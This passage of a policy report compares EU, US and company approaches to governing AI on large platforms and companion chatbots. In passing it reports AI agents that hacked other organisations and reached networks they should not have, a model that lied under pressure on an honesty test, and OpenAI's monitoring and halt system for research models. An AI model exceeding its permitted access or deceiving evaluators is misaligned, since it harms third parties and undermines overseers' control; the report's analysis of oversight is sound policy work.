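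For our network, this could mean one assessment instead of two, but the presumption is legally weak. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals are not binding on their own, though courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a law's preamble cannot justify departing from its provisions. No article of the AI Act contains the presumption in recital 118, whereas the presumption about computing operations is in Article 51. When lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, they wrote into Article 42 that high-risk systems "shall be deemed to comply" with the Act's cybersecurity rules if they meet the conditions of another EU law, but they did not write a similar article about the DSA. A company that relied on the recital alone to skip a duty would be taking a considerable risk.

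The word "corresponding" also limits the presumption. The DSA has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's ban on manipulation or its marking duty for providers, so the presumption most naturally covers the assessment and reduction of systemic risks. It also might not help an outside developer. If our network licenses the developer's model, the network carries out the DSA assessment, but the developer still has duties for a model it may sell to hundreds of other customers.

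The exception has a practical problem because the recital does not make anyone responsible for finding the new risks. A company that relies on its DSA assessment and never examines the model separately is less likely to find the risks that would end the presumption. Hacker and colleagues argue that the presumption can work only if companies assess the AI and the platform together. A search company, for instance, would have to measure both how often its AI gives false answers and how people's search habits change when an AI answer appears above the links.

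### The AI Office's powers over platform AI

In July 2026, a binding article in the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave the AI Office exclusive power to enforce the AI Act for AI systems that are very large online platforms or search engines, or are built into them. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. It would make little sense if a DSA assessment already satisfied every duty under the AI Act. A recital to the regulation makes the DSA assessment the "first point of entry" but keeps the AI Office's power to act against breaches afterwards.

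The AI Office also supervises AI systems outside platforms if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its underlying model. The exceptions are certain products under safety law, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and some systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions. The clause on platform AI has no such list. Its main limit is that it covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group, so national authorities would still supervise the shop that uses our network's advertising tool.

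AI Office staff can order a company to give them access to its AI and explain how it works. They can enter its EU offices, copy records, question employees and seal rooms, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. They can also accept binding commitments from the company, as under the DSA. A company that turns over €100 billion a year could face a fine of up to €7 billion for a banned practice or €3 billion for most other breaches, compared with €6 billion under the DSA.

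The AI Office generally has five years from the end of a continuing breach to impose a fine. Under draft rules, any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The extra time could matter a great deal for complicated investigations of feeds and assistants.

However, the regulation may make it hard for officials to combine what they know. Recital 32 allows them to use information from a DSA case in an AI Act case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. The teams handling the two cases both work for the Commission, yet one could hold test results that the other needs but cannot use.

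Because the AI Office's power is exclusive, nobody else can enforce the AI Act against a platform's own AI if the Office does nothing. Parliament's earlier amendments would also have let the authority in the provider's home country act where the Commission had not, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Under the final text, a national authority can only ask the AI Office to act and wait up to four months for an answer. The evaluation unit had 36 staff days before the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

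Early reports of enforcement are about model developers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In October, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

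The 2026 regulation also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in products covered by safety law. Most feeds and assistants are not high-risk, but the category includes AI intended to influence votes or target job advertisements, and a platform could contain either. Most systems already on the market when the rules begin will not have to follow them unless their design changes significantly.

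### Two meanings of systemic risk

The DSA and the AI Act define "systemic risk" differently, so a risk can qualify under one law but not the other. The AI Act's definition is narrower. It covers only risks that are "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread through the products built on those models. High-impact capabilities are ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

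The word "specific" can make it hard to treat a widespread harm as a systemic risk. Suppose an old model gives false answers 4% of the time and a new one 2% of the time. False answers are not specific to the new model, and it gives fewer of them. But if our network used the new model for its 28 million daily answers, people would receive 560,000 false answers a day. Hacker and colleagues therefore see only a "narrow road" to treating false answers as a systemic risk under the AI Act. They also point out that a model could lose its classification when a better one appears, even though it is as dangerous as before.

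Their own test asks how many people a harm affects, whether it damages society beyond the sum of individual injuries, whether anyone can reverse it and whether it can spread unpredictably. They apply this test at the four levels introduced earlier, and the two laws cover those levels unevenly:

| Level | Example | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model behind many services | The bad advice about chest pain | Strictest duties cover only the very large services | Systemic-risk duties apply if the model is advanced enough |
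| Several models that fail together | Shopping agents from different companies all react to the same false review | Each platform assesses its own service | Each developer assesses its own model |
| A model joined to a platform | Grok's sexual images on X | Covers the design of the service and the spread of images | Covers the model and image generator, but the feed much less |
| A model joined to an institution | Police software that repeats past bias | Mostly outside | High-risk rules, from December 2027 |

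Hacker and colleagues list interactions between AI agents, large-scale discrimination and large-scale false information among the risks that the laws do not address. However, their detailed analysis finds that the DSA explicitly names discrimination and can cover false AI answers on very large platforms, and that large-scale discrimination can also fall under the AI Act. The clearest gaps are therefore harms from interactions between several companies' agents, and false information from AI outside the largest platforms.

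Hacker and colleagues would remove the conditions about advanced models and market impact from the definition. Regulators could object that a small office needs to concentrate on a few models. Hacker and colleagues accept this as a reason to limit who has the duties, but not to exclude other dangers from the definition.

### Frontier-model laws in American states

California, New York and Illinois also regulate models directly, but with a narrower aim. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

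New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from 1 January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

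Very few platform harms fit this description. If our network's assistant gave dangerous dieting advice to 280 people a day, that would add up to more than 100,000 cases a year. But these would be separate conversations rather than one incident, and none would involve a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape. Fake sexual images, compulsive scrolling and a teenager's dependence on a chatbot don't fit the description for the same reasons. An agent like Muse comes closer because it can act through people's accounts, but it would still have to cause harm on an enormous scale.

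### Whether developers can foresee how people will use a model

Critics can argue that rules for models regulate the wrong thing, because a developer may not know that a customer plans to put its model into a feed for teenagers. The EU code's drafters partly agreed. Early drafts treated harm to fundamental rights as a core systemic risk, but the third draft moved it to a category that matters only if the developer finds such a risk, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The drafters explained that developers cannot know about many later uses, so the companies that build the products should be responsible for those uses.

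But developers can learn how a model behaves without foreseeing every product. They can test whether it flatters people, encourages delusions or helps a stranger write personalised lies, and the results will be useful whether the model ends up in a feed or a toy. Articles 5 and 50 of the AI Act apply to the finished system, so the Act doesn't rely only on prediction.

The code also requires developers to keep checking their models after release. Its commitments, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), require signatories to update their report to the AI Office if changes in a model's use, or in its integration into other systems, undermine their case that the risks are acceptable. After learning that their model was involved, signatories have 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health. If our network told its developer that the assistant now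 had 200 million users, some of them aged 13, the developer would have good reason to reopen its assessment.

This depends on the developer finding out how other companies have integrated its model. The code requires signatories to describe these integrations only as far as they know about them, and a company that downloads an open model may never contact its developer. The network knows who uses the assistant and what the feed does with its replies, but it may know very little about how the developer trained the model. Neither company can assess the risks properly alone, so the case for regulating models is much stronger as an addition to platform regulation than as a replacement for it.

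## The view that companies should govern their own AI under public commitments

Google, Meta and xAI each develop AI models and run at least one very large platform, so they avoid much of the knowledge gap that exists when separate companies do the two jobs. Meta's staff can find out how their colleagues trained a model, what it does in a feed and how many teenagers use it. Many technology executives conclude that the people with this knowledge should write the rules for their own AI, and that the public can hold them to their public promises. The current US administration largely agrees.

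### Why companies and the White House prefer commitments

Companies start from the premise, which regulators accept, that a developer knows its own system best. But even its staff can't foresee every fault. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes learning from "iterative deployment", or releasing systems in stages and correcting them as problems appear. A regulator who fixed the tests for our network's assistant two years before launch would probably test for some of the wrong things, while the network's own staff could add a test the day after they saw a strange answer.

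Rules also become outdated quickly, including the companies' own. OpenAI published the second version of its safety framework in April 2025. By August 2026, 16 months later, it was rewriting the whole framework because it was out of date, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The EU, by comparison, will have taken 40 months after the AI Act's entry into force to apply its rules for high-risk systems. But a company can also weaken its own rules just as quickly, without outside approval.

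Companies reply that they publish their commitments, so employees, journalists and rivals can compare them with what the companies do. California's SB 53 gives these commitments some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This check works only for specific promises, though. Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to take safety seriously, but people can at least tell what would break a promise not to release a model above a stated level of danger without stated safeguards.

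The Trump administration adds an economic argument. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) treats heavy regulation as an obstacle to American leadership in AI. In September 2026 President Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the same event that "safety is how trust is earned". If Huang is right, companies will make AI safe because customers leave when it isn't. Customers would plausibly leave an agent that emptied someone's bank account, but they are much less likely to leave an assistant that flatters them, because many will enjoy the flattery.

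Some companies want more law than the White House does. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls on governments to "enact safety and security requirements". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic welcomed an order on frontier models that Trump signed in June 2026, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane said at the time that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions". So at least some companies don't see commitments as a permanent substitute for law.

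### How a frontier safety framework works

Most large developers now have a frontier safety framework. OpenAI's model Astra, released in autumn 2026, is a good example of how one works.

The company first chooses risk domains, which are kinds of severe harm a model might cause, such as cyberattacks. For each domain it sets capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company treats it as dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

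Staff then test the model using stand-ins for the real danger, since nobody can let a model attack a real power station as a test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove it has. The company then looks for further evidence, for instance by asking experts to try to misuse the model. It also treats a single test result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because users may later find ways to make it perform better.

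The result determines which safeguards a model needs. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI's strictest controls already applied to Astra in August because it might reach Critical.

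When OpenAI decides whether to release a model, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The executives with the final say on safety are therefore also responsible for revenue. The framework makes it harder for them to overlook a danger, but they could still knowingly accept it.

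### What the frameworks leave out

If the developer of our network's assistant had a framework like OpenAI's, it could keep a model off the market for being good at hacking. But a model that made lonely people dependent on it would probably pass, because the company never set a threshold for dependence.

OpenAI's framework for legal requirements, which OpenAI (2026) announced that May, covers severe harms and, like California's law, counts the deaths and losses from a single incident. The frameworks of the other large companies also concentrate on sudden disasters:

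| Company and version | Main risk domains | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control | Named as a risk, but without levels of danger |
| Google, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, loss of control | One exploratory threshold |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | No threshold |
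| xAI, August 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | No threshold |

Meta revised its framework in April 2026 and added loss of control to the risks it covers. None of the versions in the table sets a threshold for emotional dependence, harm to minors or effects that appear only across millions of users.

Some of the thresholds are also lenient. xAI's framework required Grok to comply with fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous requests, but allowed it to lie in almost half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure and still pass.

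Google has gone furthest on manipulation. Its threshold describes a model that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm expected as a result. This could cover an assistant that a political party uses to talk its opponents out of voting. The threshold would be hard to apply if AI Overviews, the short answers in Google Search, tilted 2.5 billion people's views very slightly, because no single answer would change anyone substantially, even if the total effect decided an election.

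OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had listed persuasion as one of four risks to test for, and the company rated its GPT-4o model as a medium risk. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion instead through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations into covert propaganda.

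OpenAI's May 2026 framework covers manipulation again, probably because the EU's code of practice requires signatories to consider it. OpenAI still calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This argument is good for propaganda, which investigators often recognise from patterns across many accounts. However, monitoring also needs a threshold if it is to lead to action, and OpenAI has not published one for manipulation.

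Emotional dependence raises the same problem. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. The same rate on our network would mean 300,000 people. A company could reasonably regard this as tolerable or as an emergency, and its framework doesn't help it decide which. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests that month, and in October 2026 it announced new protections for teenagers, but it handles both outside its thresholds for severe risk.

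### The documents that shape a product's behaviour

An assistant's everyday behaviour depends much more on another kind of document, which tells staff or the model how the assistant should answer. Companies have treated these documents in very different ways.

OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave. It ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the company building a product, then those from the user. If our network used an OpenAI model, the network could give the assistant a cheerful tone or limit it to certain subjects, but could not tell it to work against its users. In October 2025 OpenAI added a rule that the model should support people's ties to others, even if they see it as a companion, and in December it added principles for users under 18. The Model Spec therefore covers several of the risks missing from the framework.

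Outsiders can test whether a model follows a published rule, but publishing the rule doesn't guarantee that it will. OpenAI had already told its models not to be sycophantic when it withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025.

Meta kept its equivalent rules private, and the public learned about them from a leak. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's chatbots could say. It allowed them to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and give false medical information. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it. The company confirmed the document was genuine, called the examples about children mistakes, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

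This is strong evidence against relying on knowledge alone. Meta's staff knew far more about the product than any regulator and had considered the question in detail, yet they approved rules that the company abandoned as soon as outsiders saw them. The episode also supports the argument for publishing such rules, since journalists found the fault just by reading them.

xAI started publishing its rules after a scandal. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, which is the set of instructions that a model receives before each conversation. It promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and it put Grok's prompts online.

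Two months later Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to an update, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok copy the tone and views of users' posts, including extremist ones. Readers could see some of the recent changes to Grok's instructions, including one encouraging politically incorrect claims, which helped them work out what might have gone wrong. But publishing these changes did not prevent the failure. A prompt is also only one part of the system, so people who read all of it still know little about the model's training or how X's feed spreads Grok's replies.

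### The Oversight Board

Meta has given outsiders limited power over its content decisions. Its Oversight Board, a group of lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians, began reviewing cases in 2020. Meta pays for the Board through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to punish members for an unwelcome ruling. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual pieces of content unless doing so would break the law. It must respond to the Board's wider recommendations but can reject them.

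The Board can review posts made with AI. In 2024 it ruled on sexual deepfakes of two famous women. Earlier that year, in a case about an edited video of President Biden, it called Meta's policy on manipulated media incoherent and recommended more labels. Meta soon started labelling a wider range of AI-made content, so even a recommendation that Meta is free to reject can change a policy that affects billions of people.

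The Board has much less influence over Meta's own AI. It can decide whether a deepfake stays on Instagram, but it cannot order Meta to retrain an assistant, change a ranking objective or keep a chatbot away from children. On our network, a similar board could remove an abusive public reply after a complaint. It would rarely learn about private conversations, and a user's dependence on an AI doesn't come from any single message that the board could take down.

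### OpenAI's reviews and halt system

A framework also needs staff and machinery. OpenAI has described its arrangements in detail, partly because its models broke into other organisations' computer systems during testing in 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the work into stages of research, use by its own staff and public release. A model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage, so staff have a chance to find problems while only a few people are using it. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. If monitoring detects a model reaching the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

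OpenAI has also begun to introduce safety cases, which its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk", like those in aviation and nuclear power. A team that wants to proceed must show reviewers that the risk is acceptable, even if no one has found a danger. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because engineers can't yet predict the behaviour that comes with each new level of capability as well as they can predict an aeroplane's.

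If something goes wrong during research, OpenAI staff can use a halt system named Control Room. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system tracks the jobs in which research models produce output and stops a job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes the steps. A monitoring model checks the research model's reasoning and actions, and either raises an alarm or pauses the job, depending on the risk. Control Room marks the job as stopped, and the computers that run the model then reject its next request. This can take up to 35 seconds because stored permissions take time to expire. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the computers reject all the requests it controls.

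A platform would need something similar for the public. On our network, which gives about 330 answers a second, a 35-second delay would let through roughly 11,600 answers. Many more could get through before anyone noticed a fault, since Grok's faulty update ran for 16 hours. Control Room doesn't cover OpenAI's public services, for which the company has separate ways to withdraw a model. Stopping a research job is also a much easier decision than stopping an assistant that millions of people are using for work.

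Outsiders have begun to check some of these arrangements. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI, includes protocols for settling disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. This partly answers the complaint that companies assess themselves. But OpenAI invited the assessors, and a company with more to hide could choose not to invite any.

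### The White House accord

The US government has tried to make such checks normal without passing a law. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

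Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes an accord with four layers of control. Companies should monitor their most advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and make sure the models don't get into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it independently, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding".

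Its signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

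These dates make the promises easier to check, since whether a company has an auditor on New Year's Day is a yes-or-no question. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet its own deadline before its auditor had examined anything. None of the five commitments with dates requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, whereas the DSA requires very large platforms in the EU to publish their audit reports.

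The accord also covers only part of what platforms do. It concerns frontier models, so it probably does not apply to an ordinary feed-ranking system, and the risks it lists don't include dependence or harm to children. Google, Meta and xAI, which run some of the largest platforms, signed it, but Microsoft, Amazon and TikTok did not.

### Whether commitments last under competition

Suppose Google and Meta could each delay a new assistant for three months to study whether it makes teenagers dependent on it. Each might be happy to wait if the other did. But if only Google waits, Meta may win users who never return to Google, so each company has a reason to release first whatever the other does. A voluntary commitment has to hold under this pressure without a court to enforce it.

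Anthropic offers the clearest case of a company withdrawing a public commitment. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

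Anthropic's argument is reasonable, and it may be right that pausing alone would have made the world less safe. But the same reasoning applies to nearly every promise that could put a company at a competitive disadvantage, and competition was already easy to foresee in 2023. OpenAI was more open about this from the start. Its April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it announced the change and judged the overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

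Companies have also broken much less demanding promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI had produced only a draft by then, promised a final version within three months and took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 several weeks before it published a safety report, saying the release was experimental. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on public evidence that they had kept an earlier set of promises from 2023. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The scores covered only what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they showed.

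OpenAI, however, has held back its own work when no law required it to. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It paused the training and testing of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, and in late September it cancelled a model's release, as reported in Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). These decisions must have been expensive.

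Still, both pauses came after OpenAI's models had gained access to systems or networks they should not have reached. Basu also relays a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the hacking began. The company was also under government pressure. Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026) reports that in June the administration had asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access one customer at a time. OpenAI's record is therefore better evidence that a company will stop after an embarrassing failure than that it will stop because a threshold requires it to.

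A platform's slower harms are less likely to produce such a failure. A model's hack of another company has a date and a victim with lawyers, but an assistant that makes people dependent may look like a successful product for years, with more conversations and higher revenue each quarter. A commitment to limit this dependence would cost the company money while the product was doing well. OpenAI's own proposal for slowing frontier development combines "collective action among frontier labs" with government intervention, so that no company has to hold back alone.

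## The view that users should be protected by consumer law, child-safety law and courts

A company can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes, and no user can hold it to the old version. Many American lawyers, parents and state officials therefore prefer laws that directly address injuries to people. They argue that harm to a particular person is the strongest reason for controlling platform AI. Almost everyone agrees that a product shouldn't hurt a child, even if they disagree about what a good feed looks like.

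Lawmakers can also write specific rules about this kind of harm. Suppose a 15-year-old tells our network's assistant that she wants to hurt herself. The DSA requires the network to assess and reduce risks to minors' well-being, but lawyers could argue for years about whether it did enough. A narrower law can require the assistant to refer her to a crisis service, and a journalist could quickly check this with a test account. If the network breaks the rule and she comes to harm, the law can let her family sue without waiting for a regulator. The court would have to decide what happened to her and whether the network was to blame, but not how the network affects society.

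The United States also has a much older and broader rule, which lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices in almost any industry. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits don't outweigh the injury. If an assistant wasted an adult's evening with flattery, that probably wouldn't be unfair, since the adult could close the app. The FTC would have a better case if the assistant made a child dependent on it.

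### How many people use chatbots for company

The UK regulator Ofcom published new figures for children and adults in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) on 24 November. It surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Among the children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those users, 53% had used one for schoolwork and 9% (about 7% of the children online) for company or someone to talk to.

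The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026) adds that 35% of the child users talk to a chatbot every day, and that just over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had role-played with one. Ofcom also surveyed 2,081 adults in Great Britain, of whom 64% had recently used a chatbot, 12% had talked with AI characters and 8% had used a chatbot for their mental health.

How many children appear to treat chatbots as friends depends heavily on the survey question. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 British children by the charity Internet Matters, 35% of those who used chatbots said that talking to one was like talking to a friend. A child who used a chatbot only for homework could agree with that. But the charity's report, *Me, Myself, & AI* (2025), found that 16% of vulnerable children used chatbots because they wanted a friend.

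Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes a nationally representative US survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used one. But most young people seem to treat AI as a tool. Only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed it "a lot", and only 4% of young people named ChatGPT as the platform they couldn't live without.

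None of these surveys measured harm. They suggest that companionship is a minority use, but a small share of a very large number of children is still many children. British law covers some of this use poorly. Ofcom says the Online Safety Act doesn't apply to a chatbot that talks only to one user at a time, doesn't search several websites or databases and can't produce pornography. A companion app could meet all three conditions and still make a lonely child more isolated.

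### The FTC's orders to chatbot companies

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to report on chatbots that act as companions. They were Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, Snap, xAI, OpenAI and Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI. Most of them belong to groups that run large platforms. The FTC used its power to study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

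Insurance Journal's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) reports that the FTC asked companies how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots, and how they limit children's use. Stocktwits' *Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI Among Companies Facing FTC Inquiry* says the requested data included users' ages, the time they spend, the most popular characters and how often chatbots have sexual conversations with minors. The questions are good, and outsiders can't answer most of them. Publishing the results would show how much time children spend with a platform's assistant, which the surveys can only estimate.

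But such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. A chatbot company will have replaced its model several times in that time.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that the investigation began in the summer. Unlike the agency's 2025 study, the investigation can lead to penalties. The Associated Press connected it with AI agents that had hacked other organisations' websites, so it may do little about AI companionship.

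### Companion laws in California and New York

The first two American states to regulate companion chatbots chose similar duties but very different ways of enforcing them:

| | California's SB 243 | New York's companion law |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Chatbots covered | Those that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations | Those that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue |
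| Disclosure of AI | If a reasonable person could mistake it for a human | At the start, though no more than once a day, and every three hours of continued use |
| Self-harm | A published protocol for preventing such content and referring users to crisis services | A protocol for detecting such thoughts and referring users to crisis services |
| Minors | Disclosure of AI, a reminder to take a break every three hours and measures against sexual material | No separate rules |
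| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

The right to sue could make California's law much stronger, because families don't need to persuade an official to take up their case. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, also says this right allows lawsuits without a regulator, and lists Connecticut's SB 5 among the laws that limit companion services.

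These laws can cover an assistant inside a platform. If our network's assistant remembers its users and chats about their lives, California's definition probably includes it, even if the network calls it a search tool. New York's definition is easier to avoid because it requires all three features. If product managers stopped the assistant from asking unprompted questions about feelings, the law might no longer apply. That change would be an improvement for some users, although the assistant could still flatter them.

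The three-hour reminders look weak. In the American survey, young people who had used AI the previous day had spent about an hour with it. A typical child would therefore never see a reminder, and a child who talks to an assistant for 40 minutes every night might become dependent on it without seeing one. The self-harm protocols are more useful because they apply from the first message.

Some lawmakers want stricter rules. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom worried that it would amount to a ban. That month Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. Another Senate bill from that autumn, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products and let people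 sue their developers in federal court. This would answer one of the hardest questions in the chatbot cases, whether a chatbot is legally a product.

### Removing intimate images within 48 hours

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms that mainly host users' content to remove such images on request.

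If a student's classmate makes a fake sexual picture of her and posts it on our network, she can send the network a signed request that identifies the picture, explains that she didn't consent and gives her contact details. The network then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC can seek penalties if the network doesn't comply. She doesn't have to prove who made the picture, which model he used or whether the network assessed its risks properly.

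This removal duty is about as clear as a platform's obligations can be, but it begins only after publication. Two days is long enough for a whole school to see the picture, and a cropped version may not count as identical. The duty also doesn't stop a company from offering the image generator, so it wouldn't have made xAI change Grok, though it would have helped people find and remove the images Grok made on X.

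Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, worry instead that platforms will remove lawful material. The Act protects platforms that do this in good faith, but it doesn't require them to let the person who posted the material respond. A platform with thousands of requests and a two-day deadline therefore has good reason to delete material before checking whether the request is valid. Someone could use a false request to remove a lawful news photograph. Congress could reduce this problem by adding an appeal process while keeping the deadline.

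### Lawsuits over the design of feeds

For most of the internet's history, American courts dismissed claims like these early. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a stranger's video harms a teenager, she generally can't sue the platform for carrying it.

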